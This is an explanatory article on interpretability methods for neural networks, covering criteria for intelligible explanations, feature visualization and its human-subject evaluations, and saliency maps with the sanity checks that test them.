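# Human-understandable representations of neural network internals

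## What makes an account of a network's internals intelligible

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. Programmers choose the layout of the arithmetic, but a training procedure adjusts most of the numbers in it, sometimes billions, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down how the finished network tells a dog from a wolf, so anyone who wants to know has to work it out afterwards. This work is called interpretability.

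In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) count a procedure as an interpretability method if it describes what an AI system computes in "human-understandable terms", and call it "inner" if it deals with the structures inside a network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe current methods as "largely human-centric", meaning that researchers want an understanding people can reason with, whether a verbal description, a plot or a list of likely words. The phrase "human-understandable terms" raises a difficulty, because an account can be right about a network without being useful to a person, or useful without being right.

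### A network small enough to read

Suppose a toy language model takes a two-word restaurant review and produces a third word, either "recommended" or "avoid". Each word is a token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes (in real models, a token is often only part of a word). For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In the toy model, this list has three numbers and starts as (2, 0, 0) for "good", (−2, 0, 0) for "bad", (0, 1, 0) for "not" and (0, 0, 0) for "very".

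A layer is one stage of the arithmetic. It reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in. The toy's first layer copies the middle number of the first word onto the second word, so in "not bad" the list at "bad" becomes (−2, 1, 0). Layers in real language models also add their results to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the sum of the starting list and everything earlier layers have written.

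The second layer has four neurons. A neuron is a single unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and puts out one number, or zero if the sum is negative. Write *t* for the first number in the stream (the tone of the word) and *n* for the middle one (whether "not" came before):

- neuron 1 = max(0, *t*)
- neuron 2 = max(0, *t* + 3*n* − 3)
- neuron 3 = max(0, −*t*)
- neuron 4 = max(0, −0.2*t* + 0.6*n* − 0.6)

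A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and the list of all four numbers is also called an activation. The layer multiplies the four numbers by 1, −2, −1 and 10, adds the products, and writes the total into the third place of the residual stream. The output is "recommended" if the total is positive and "avoid" if it is negative.

| Review | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Total |
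|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| not good | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| very bad | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| not bad | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | +2 |

A fixed set of weights such as (1, −2, −1, 10) is a direction. Four activations mark a point in a space of four dimensions, and the weighted sum measures how far along the direction that point lies. "Very good" and "not bad" lie equally far along this direction although they have no active neuron in common, which is why researchers study directions as well as single neurons. When researchers think a neuron or direction represents some property of the input, they call that property a feature. A concept is a category that people already use and can name, such as "criticism". Neuron 4 matches a concept closely, since it is active only when someone denies a criticism. Neurons in real networks seldom match concepts this closely, perhaps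 because a network stores more features than it has neurons.

### Why the numbers are not enough

A patient reader can check the toy example by hand, and in principle could do the same for a large network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input, and can alter any part of the system and rerun it with perfect repeatability. Biologists have no comparable access to the systems they study. Yet researchers still cannot explain how a network does most of what it does. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses "black box" to mean a system whose parameters are all known but whose workings remain obscure.

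Elhage and colleagues studied a very simple language model, with a single layer and no MLP neurons. They multiplied out its weights until each entry had a plain meaning, such as how strongly one token attends to another, or how much an earlier token raises or lowers the chance of a given next token. This fully explained the algorithm. But with a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, a single table of these entries has about 2.5 billion of them. They compare the result to knowing how to query a large database, and concede that there is "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head".

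Neuroscientists mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but the map did not by itself explain how the worm behaves. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and addresses it with David Marr's view that an information-processing system needs description at several levels. For a cash register, the computational level is what it does, which is add. The algorithmic level is how it adds, which may be by summing the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum passes nine. The implementation level is the gears or silicon that perform these steps. For a neural network, researchers have the complete implementation but must discover the algorithm and the computation.

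A higher-level account is shorter than the thing it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore tie understanding to compression, because someone who has grasped a regularity can regenerate the data from it. They note that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand, so they define explanations as compressions that help people understand. This is sensible, but it leaves open what makes a compression helpful.

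### Simulating a model, taking it apart, putting the explanation to use

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several meanings. In one of these, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The toy passes this test. Simulatability depends on a model's size rather than its type, so a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can fail where a compact neural network succeeds. People may disagree about how much time is reasonable, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep that disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

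A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, a property Lipton connects with the term "intelligibility" in earlier work. A model can be decomposable even when a person can't simulate it, because they can consult one labelled part without holding the others in mind. But the labels need careful interpretation. In a model of flu risk, for example, the sign of the weight on vaccination can depend on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so someone who reads that weight alone could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

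Lipton also lists transparency of the training procedure, such as a proof that it always settles on the same solution, but this concerns how a model was produced more than what it contains. He observes that humans have none of these kinds of transparency. People explain their decisions afterward, in words, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. Captions and pictures made from a trained network are also after-the-fact explanations.

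Another approach is to ask what people can do with an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person, or present it, in terms that the person understands, and propose three levels at which to evaluate it:

- **Application-grounded:** specialists do their real job with the explanation in hand, as when doctors make diagnoses. The baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped them.
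- **Human-grounded:** lay people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation).
- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody takes part, and the researcher measures a stand-in such as how few weights the model uses. This suits best a stand-in that earlier experiments with people have shown to be a good one, though Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow it for methods that are still immature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

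Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask what basic units an explanation is made of, and they call these units "cognitive chunks". A chunk may be a single pixel or a whole chair, and a clinician has chunks that a patient lacks. Whether an explanation is intelligible therefore depends on the reader's training and how much time they have.

Human-grounded experiments have given sobering results. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected more than 2,100 responses from people who predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input, helped them when the data came as a table. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit the inputs and watch the predictions and explanations change. Afterwards they predicted the model's outputs on new examples only slightly better than chance, and the explanations made no difference.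 This held even for a linear model that uses the words in a text but ignores their order. Such a model is about as decomposable as a model gets, so evidently people cannot always predict a model's outputs even when each of its parts has a meaning.

These tests share the idea that an explanation is intelligible if it lets a person predict, check or change what the network does.

### Convincing people and matching the network

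An explanation can also persuade people without being true of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Their worst case is a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the program made that prediction. Lipton had warned that developers might, deliberately or not, optimise for such explanations, as when an admissions office cites "leadership" to explain a decision that was actually based on race.

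An explanation can help people use a model without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with more sensible-looking highlights, so they catch more errors and do better at their task. The highlights are intelligible in the practical sense that they help people check the model, but they give no information about which words drove the answer.

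An account can also be faithful without being intelligible. The full list of a network's weights is as faithful as an account can be, but nobody can understand the network by reading it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a subtler example. In the systems it discusses, one model describes an activation in text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. The two models could end up using a private code of apparent gibberish, in which each token stands for a direction in activation space. The rebuilding would succeed, but a human reader would learn nothing from the text.

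Plausibility and faithfulness have to be measured in different ways. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure plausibility by collecting ratings or by comparing an explanation with one that a person wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither procedure can establish faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) support their argument. Training methods that made a model's explanations more plausible improved their fidelity less consistently, and another method made the model more robust against a misleading shortcut while its fidelity score fell.

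Prediction tests fall somewhere between tests of intelligibility and tests of faithfulness. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, because both concern whether the model's outputs can be recovered from its explanations. But it also warns that an explanation may leak the answer, which is close to what the highlighted punctuation does. An explanation that lets a person predict the model's outputs well is therefore intelligible, but it may not be faithful.

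An explanation that matches a model's outputs perfectly may still be wrong about how the model produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. In one account of the toy model, it has memorised the four reviews and looks up the verdict. In another, it starts from the tone of the second word and, if "not" came first, adds a correction twice as large in the opposite direction. Both accounts give the right verdict for all four reviews, but only the second fits the activations in the table.

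An explanation shorter than the network leaves things out, so it will not match the network everywhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose that researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

### One activation in four forms

The toy network's activation for "not bad", written as raw numbers, is (0, 0, 2, 0.4). These numbers are the full output of the four neurons and all a computer needs to finish the calculation, but a person can't tell from them what the neurons respond to.

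As a picture, the same activation might be a bar chart:

```
neuron 1 |
neuron 2 |
neuron 3 |████████████████████
neuron 4 |████
```

The chart shows proportions but not exact values, which is a reasonable tradeoff for someone who wants to compare many activations at a glance. It also draws attention to the long bar, which represents neuron 3. That neuron is active whenever the second word is critical, so a viewer would probably expect the verdict "avoid". They would be wrong, because the layer multiplies the short bar's value by 10, so the short bar contributes +4 and the long bar only −2. The chart doesn't show these weights.

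A label summarizes the activation in a word or two. Someone might choose "criticism" based on the long bar, which is plausible but predicts the wrong verdict. "Denied criticism" is better, though it describes the kind of input without its strength. If "terrible" starts at −3 in the residual stream, "not terrible" produces (0, 0, 3, 0.6) and gets the same label, so nobody could recover the numbers from the label.

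A sentence can describe how the parts relate, as in "The second word is critical, but the first word denies it, so the verdict is favourable." This leaves out the sizes, but the "so" expresses a causal claim that a researcher can test by ablation, which means removing part of an activation to see how the output changes. Setting neuron 4 to zero moves the total from +2 to −2 and changes "recommended" to "avoid", as one would expect from the sentence. By contrast, nothing in the four numbers corresponds to the politeness or mediocrity in "The reviewer is being polite about a mediocre meal", although that sentence reads at least as well and many people would find it more insightful.

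With four neurons, anyone can go back to the table and catch the mistake. But a large language model has tens of thousands of numbers in the residual stream at every token, so people often look only at the picture, label or sentence. What do people gain and lose by putting a network's internals into a form small enough for a person to take in?

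## Synthetic pictures of what a neuron responds to

The bar chart for "not bad" showed how four neurons responded to one input. People who study a network often want the reverse, a picture of the inputs that activate one particular neuron. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for such inputs by recording from cells in a cat's visual cortex while showing the animal different images, but they could only try the images they had. With an artificial network, a computer can construct an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Researchers call this feature visualization, or activation maximization. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and it became one of the most popular ways to study networks that classify photographs.

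### From noise to a picture

Much of the work has used GoogLeNet, or Inception V1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, meaning it applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. The outputs of one detector at all positions make up a channel. Researchers usually make a picture for a channel's average, which is a single number and so can be treated like one neuron's activation. Many papers use "unit" for both neurons and channels.

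Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the procedure:

1. Fill an image with random noise and feed it to the network.
2. Work out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation, and by how much. This list of effects is the gradient.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation.
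4. Repeat. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for most of their pictures.

The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Write *x* for the image, *a*(*x*) for the neuron's activation, *R*(*x*) for a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ for the weight of that penalty. The picture is then

*x*\* = argmax over *x* of [ *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) ]

and each step, of size η, replaces *x* with *x* + η∇[ *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) ].

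For a whole category such as "Labrador retriever", the procedure can raise either the probability that the network assigns to the category or the raw score from which the network calculates that probability. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by raising the raw score, perhaps because the easiest way to make one category more probable is often to make the others less probable.

### The penalty shapes the picture

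Without a penalty, the resulting image activates the neuron strongly but looks to a person like noise full of fine, meaningless patterns. Olah and colleagues call it "a kind of neural network optical illusion". They say they don't fully understand why these patterns form, but part of the cause seems to be the way convolutional networks skip over and pool neighbouring pixels.

A small example shows how the penalty changes the outcome. The image is four pixels in a row, each white (+1) or black (−1), and the neuron's activation is max(0, *p*₁ − 3*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ − *p*₄). The penalty *R* is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels.

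| Image | Activation | *R* | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.75 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white, black, white, black | 8 | 12 | **8** | −1 | −16 |
| black, black, white, white | 4 | 4 | 4 | **1** | −4 |
| all white | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With no penalty, the best image is a set of stripes one pixel wide. A moderate penalty (λ = 0.75) makes it a single edge, which activates the neuron only half as much, and a heavy penalty makes it blank. Someone who saw only the edge would call the neuron an edge detector. That would be a poor account of what the neuron computes, although it might predict the neuron's behaviour on photographs quite well, since photographs contain many edges and few stripes that thin. The viewer also couldn't tell from the picture that a person had chosen the penalty.

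Researchers chose penalties largely by looking at the results. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new ones because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognisable images. Some penalties blur the image or punish differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also genuine edges. Another technique shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes survive. A more drastic option is to generate the image with a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. This gives the most photographic results, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the second network.

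Olah and colleagues place all these choices on a spectrum from unpenalised noise to real photographs from the dataset, picked because they activate the neuron. Moving towards the photographs makes the picture easier to read but also brings back features that happen to occur together. Most photographs of dogs' eyes also show dogs' faces, for instance, so a collection of them won't reveal which of the two the neuron responds to.

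### Several pictures of one neuron

This is the main argument for building images instead of collecting them: optimization may separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. A single optimized image can still mislead. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose picture showed eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several images at once and added a term that rewards them for differing:

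*C* = − Σ cos(*G*ᵢ, *G*ⱼ), summed over all pairs of different images *i* and *j*

Here *G*ᵢ records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same places in image *i*, and cos measures how similar two of these records are. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one that activated the neuron and showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

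The extra term can add unrelated details to a picture just to make it different. For some neurons, the varied pictures also have no obvious theme in common. One neuron, for example, responded to cats, foxes and cars.

### Pictures in place of names

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) uses these pictures to label a network's activations. When GoogLeNet processes a photograph of a Labrador, it produces a long list of activations for each position in the image, identified only by channel number. A "semantic dictionary" sorts the list by size and replaces each channel's number with its picture. At the dog's head, the reader sees pictures resembling a floppy ear, a snout and fur. The pictures can be combined with estimates of how much each channel contributed to the classification, such as how much the floppy ear counted towards "Labrador retriever".

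*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives three cases in which describing a neuron in words, rather than with a picture, loses information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the single label "floppy ear" would merge them. Other patterns are familiar to the eye but have no convenient name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn a category so alien to people that words couldn't describe it at all. A list of concepts drawn up beforehand can't include a category that nobody thought to name, but a picture can at least show it.

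A layer has hundreds of channels and, counting every position separately, tens of thousands of neurons, which is too many for a person to look at a picture of each. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore grouped neurons that were active together on a given photograph, which left a handful of pictures. They wanted the display to be "human scale" and acknowledged that any such grouping loses information. Groups that fit one photograph also don't carry over to others.

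### What people can predict from the pictures

For years the case for feature visualization rested mostly on how the pictures looked. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test whether the pictures help people predict activations in the middle of a network. In the main experiment, ten participants saw nine images that activate a GoogLeNet channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs. The photographs were meant as a simple baseline, but participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with them.

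The test questions also used photographs, which could give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how a network handles natural images, which seems right for most practical purposes. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Channels picked by hand for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, so the examples in the original work were not unusually good.

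If synthetic pictures isolate causes, they should be most useful for predicting how a change to an image affects a unit's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers and two experts. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and chose the copy that still activated the unit more. One patch was placed where it would lower the activation most, and the other where it would lower it least. Each crowd worker saw one type of reference image, or none.

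| Reference images | Which photograph? (Borowski and colleagues) | Which patch? (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Synthetic and photographs together | not tested | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key part | not tested | 66–67% |
| None | near 50% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% in both tasks. In the patch task, people reached 60% without any reference images, presumably because a patch over the main object usually matters more than a patch over the sky. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63%. Synthetic pictures raised people's score by seven points, to four points above this simple rule, and photographs helped just as much. The two experts, who had designed the task, were only slightly better than the crowd workers. These results give only weak support to the claim that optimized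 pictures show causes where photographs show only correlations. However, the test used patches of a single size, which may be too coarse to separate the effect of an eye from that of the face around it.

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, and a larger or more accurate network might have neurons that are easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on about a million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, in the same task that Borowski and colleagues had used. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic pictures for every network. The synthetic pictures may have done poorly partly because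 the designers of the method had tuned it mainly for GoogLeNet, but this can't explain why photographs were no more helpful for the newer networks than for GoogLeNet.

The same study found a more worrying result when the photographs in the task were slightly less extreme. In the standard task, people choose between the most and least activating photographs in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the task with photographs at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. People had learned little about what a unit responds to beyond the few images that activate it most.

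Even the scores on the standard task are too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the range, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should have been guessing, but they still chose correctly 60% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. Because this shortcut helps more with some networks than others, it can reverse a ranking. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 experiment, 83% to 80%, but it scores lower when each result is measured from its own baseline. The shortcut does not explain the advantage of photographs over synthetic pictures, which Borowski and colleagues also found when they showed no weakly activating images.

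### Whether the network treats the pictures like photographs

A synthetic picture that a person finds helpful could still activate a neuron through different processing in earlier layers than real photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested for this in GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the neurons in the last layer because each one stands for a known category. They fed the synthetic picture for a category such as "cat" back into the network and compared its activations, layer by layer, with those from real photographs of cats. They scaled the similarity so that 1 matches two photographs of the same category and 0 matches photographs of different categories.

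The score was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations from a cat picture resembled those from cat photographs no more than those from photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would not be a problem, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in colour and texture. But the mismatch extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They tested only one visualization method on the last layer of one network, so the result does not establish that all such pictures fail, but it is a reason to run the same check on others. They also showed that someone with access to a network can deliberately make its visualizations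 misleading.

Their other argument is mathematical. Feature visualization looks for the input that maximizes a function, but the location of a maximum reveals little about the function's values elsewhere. For example, two neurons might respond only to the brightness of an image, both with an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white. One is already close to 1 at dark grey, while the other stays near 0 until the image is almost white. Their visualizations are identical, even though for most greys one activation is close to 1 and the other is near 0.

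Geirhos and colleagues make this precise with a theorem about predicting a function *f* from the inputs where it is largest and smallest and its values there, *f*max and *f*min. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than (*f*max − *f*min)/2, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For every *f*, there is another function with the same maximum and minimum, at the same inputs, on which the strategy's worst error is at least that large. This holds for neural networks in general, for trained networks, and even for functions known to always increase. In these cases, the person can't even reliably tell whether an activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. A better guarantee is possible only if the person already knows a great deal about *f*, for instance that it is a straight line with a single input. If *f* is known to change slowly enough, the person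 can at least tell which end of the range an activation will be nearer.

A guarantee has to hold even for the worst-case function, and a trained network may be much better behaved. Participants who scored 82% with synthetic pictures had clearly learned something true about GoogLeNet. But the theorem is consistent with the collapse in accuracy at the 99th percentile, where knowing what activates a neuron most was no longer enough.

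### Using the pictures as hints

Olah and colleagues, who helped develop feature visualization, wrote that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they looked at varied pictures alongside photographs that activate a neuron to different degrees. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* adds that thinking of a neuron as a floppy-ear detector can be useful even if it isn't a perfect one. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using the pictures to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with other methods, including real images. With the fur neuron, for example, the varied pictures suggested an idea that was then tested with photographs.

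The experiments offer only limited support for this defence. Combining synthetic pictures with photographs gave no advantage in the patch task, and the synthetic pictures were already a varied set of the kind Olah and colleagues recommend. But participants answered within seconds and could not test an idea on new images, as a researcher would. None of these studies measured how often a synthetic picture leads a researcher to a correct idea that photographs alone would not have suggested, which is the benefit the defenders care about most.

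Recent work has also tried to improve the pictures. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) extended the method to intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from real images that activate the neuron and adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers are spread over roughly the same range of values as the real images' activations, instead of maximising activation. This avoids images that, for example, repeat a dog's eye fifty times, because they produce too many high activations.

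Görgün and colleagues also tested whether a network correctly classifies pictures generated to represent its categories. ResNet-50 assigned the right category to only 21% of the pictures made with Olah and colleagues' technique, even though the technique had been raising that category's score. It classified 99.9% of VITAL's pictures correctly. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the true category than their descriptions of pictures from older methods.

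VITAL gets these results by relying more on real photographs, which brings back the problem of coincidences. If most photographs of an animal show grass, matching their activations will tend to reproduce the grass. VITAL therefore gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen neuron, which reduces the problem to the extent that it estimates those contributions correctly. The study compared VITAL's pictures with other synthetic pictures, so it remains unclear whether VITAL's are more useful than the photographs it starts from.

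Colin and colleagues showed people a synthetic picture together with nine photographs that strongly activate a feature and heat maps marking where the feature is active in each photograph. The features were directions, not single neurons, in six vision transformers. Participants either clicked where the feature would be active in a new image or described the feature in their own words, rather than choosing between two photographs. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size. Features confined to a small region of the image were easier to understand than diffuse ones, but this pattern is tentative because the study covered only six models. Because everyone saw all three kinds of image, the scores can't be used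 to tell how much the synthetic picture contributed.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. Participants were most confident, by a small margin, when they described the features of the model DINOv2. Yet those features ranked last on the click measure, and different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed less than for any other model.

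## Heat maps that mark the important pixels

A synthetic picture is meant to show what a neuron responds to in general. Someone who wants to know why a network classified a particular photograph as a wolf usually looks at a saliency map instead, a heat map of the photograph in which the brightest pixels supposedly mattered most to the classification.

### From a gradient to a map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model that is easy to read. If the score for a category is a weighted sum of the pixels, then the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but for very small changes to an image *I*₀ it behaves almost like one:

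*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

Here *S* is the score and *w* is its gradient, the list of effects that feature visualization uses to alter an image. A saliency map displays the gradient without changing the image. Each pixel has three colour values, so Simonyan and colleagues drew the largest of the three effects, ignoring sign. Combined with a standard method for separating objects from backgrounds, the maps located objects with an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 contest. The winning entry had an error rate of 29.9%, but its training data included the objects' positions.

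For the phrase "not bad", a small change in *n* (whether "not" came first) changes the total in the first section's review model six times as much as an equal change in *t* (the tone of the second word), so the saliency map gives "not" a 6 and "bad" a 1. The map for "not good" has the same values, although the other two neurons are active and the verdict is the opposite. A saliency map ranks the inputs but doesn't describe what the network computes between input and output.

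Gradient maps of photographs tend to look grainy. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) got sharper maps with guided backpropagation. A computer finds the gradient by working backwards from the score to the pixels, passing a value down through a neuron only if that neuron was active. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative values at each neuron, so many more pixels end up at exactly zero and the map shows crisp shapes on a blank background.

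Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the sharper map is no longer a gradient. In "not bad", neuron 3 lowers the total, so guided backpropagation leaves it out. This raises the value for "bad" from 1 to 2, although the real effect of changing *t* is still 1.

Other methods alter the gradient differently. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. GradCAM works with the channels of the last convolutional layer, so it produces a coarse blob. Guided GradCAM multiplies that blob by a guided backpropagation map to add detail.

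### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Nobody knows what the correct map for a photograph is, so researchers often chose between these methods by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't require a correct map. Both are based on the idea that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

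In one test, researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until every layer was random. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. They used Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and several small networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothes.

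The other test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trains a new network on them. The small networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that looks the same as it did for a network trained on the correct labels can't explain the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare such a map to an explanation of a CT scan that doesn't change when the diagnoses in the training data are assigned at random.

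| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| GradCAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but most of the digit stays marked |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | outline remains, signs change | outline remains, signs change |

Guided GradCAM also failed the weight test. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The similarity fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers when they counted positive and negative values as different, but it stayed high when they ignored the signs, and a viewer could still make out a bird after many layers had been randomised. Part of the reason is that these methods multiply the gradient by the image itself, so the image remains visible regardless of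 the gradient.

The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a photograph without a neural network or any training. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer network that slides a random three-by-three detector over an image and adds up the positive results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons that cover it are active. In a flat patch of sky, the same ones are active everywhere, so the gradient is uniform. At an edge, the pattern changes, so the edge can show up in the map even though the network is untrained.

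Such an outline is persuasive because a person asked why the picture shows a bird would also point to the bird's edges. The viewer already knows it is a bird, sees the beak and wing highlighted, and takes this as confirmation that the network used them.

### Objections to the tests

Researchers still run the weight test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but they disagree about what its results mean. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the test. A picture from the digit dataset contains only a digit, so maps from the trained and random networks may agree because the digit is the right thing to mark.

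Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct heat map would differ from an untrained network's. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the one from a chosen group of five categories. After training, guided backpropagation marked the espresso and left the baboon dark, while the maps of an untrained network marked both. The plain gradient gave the same results. They conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

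These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the network. But a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph might still look the same if the network had learned nothing.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because two random maps never resemble each other, so the test favours gradient maps, which are noisy. Randomising only the top layers also preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a good map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. In some networks, connections that skip layers also carry information around the randomised part.

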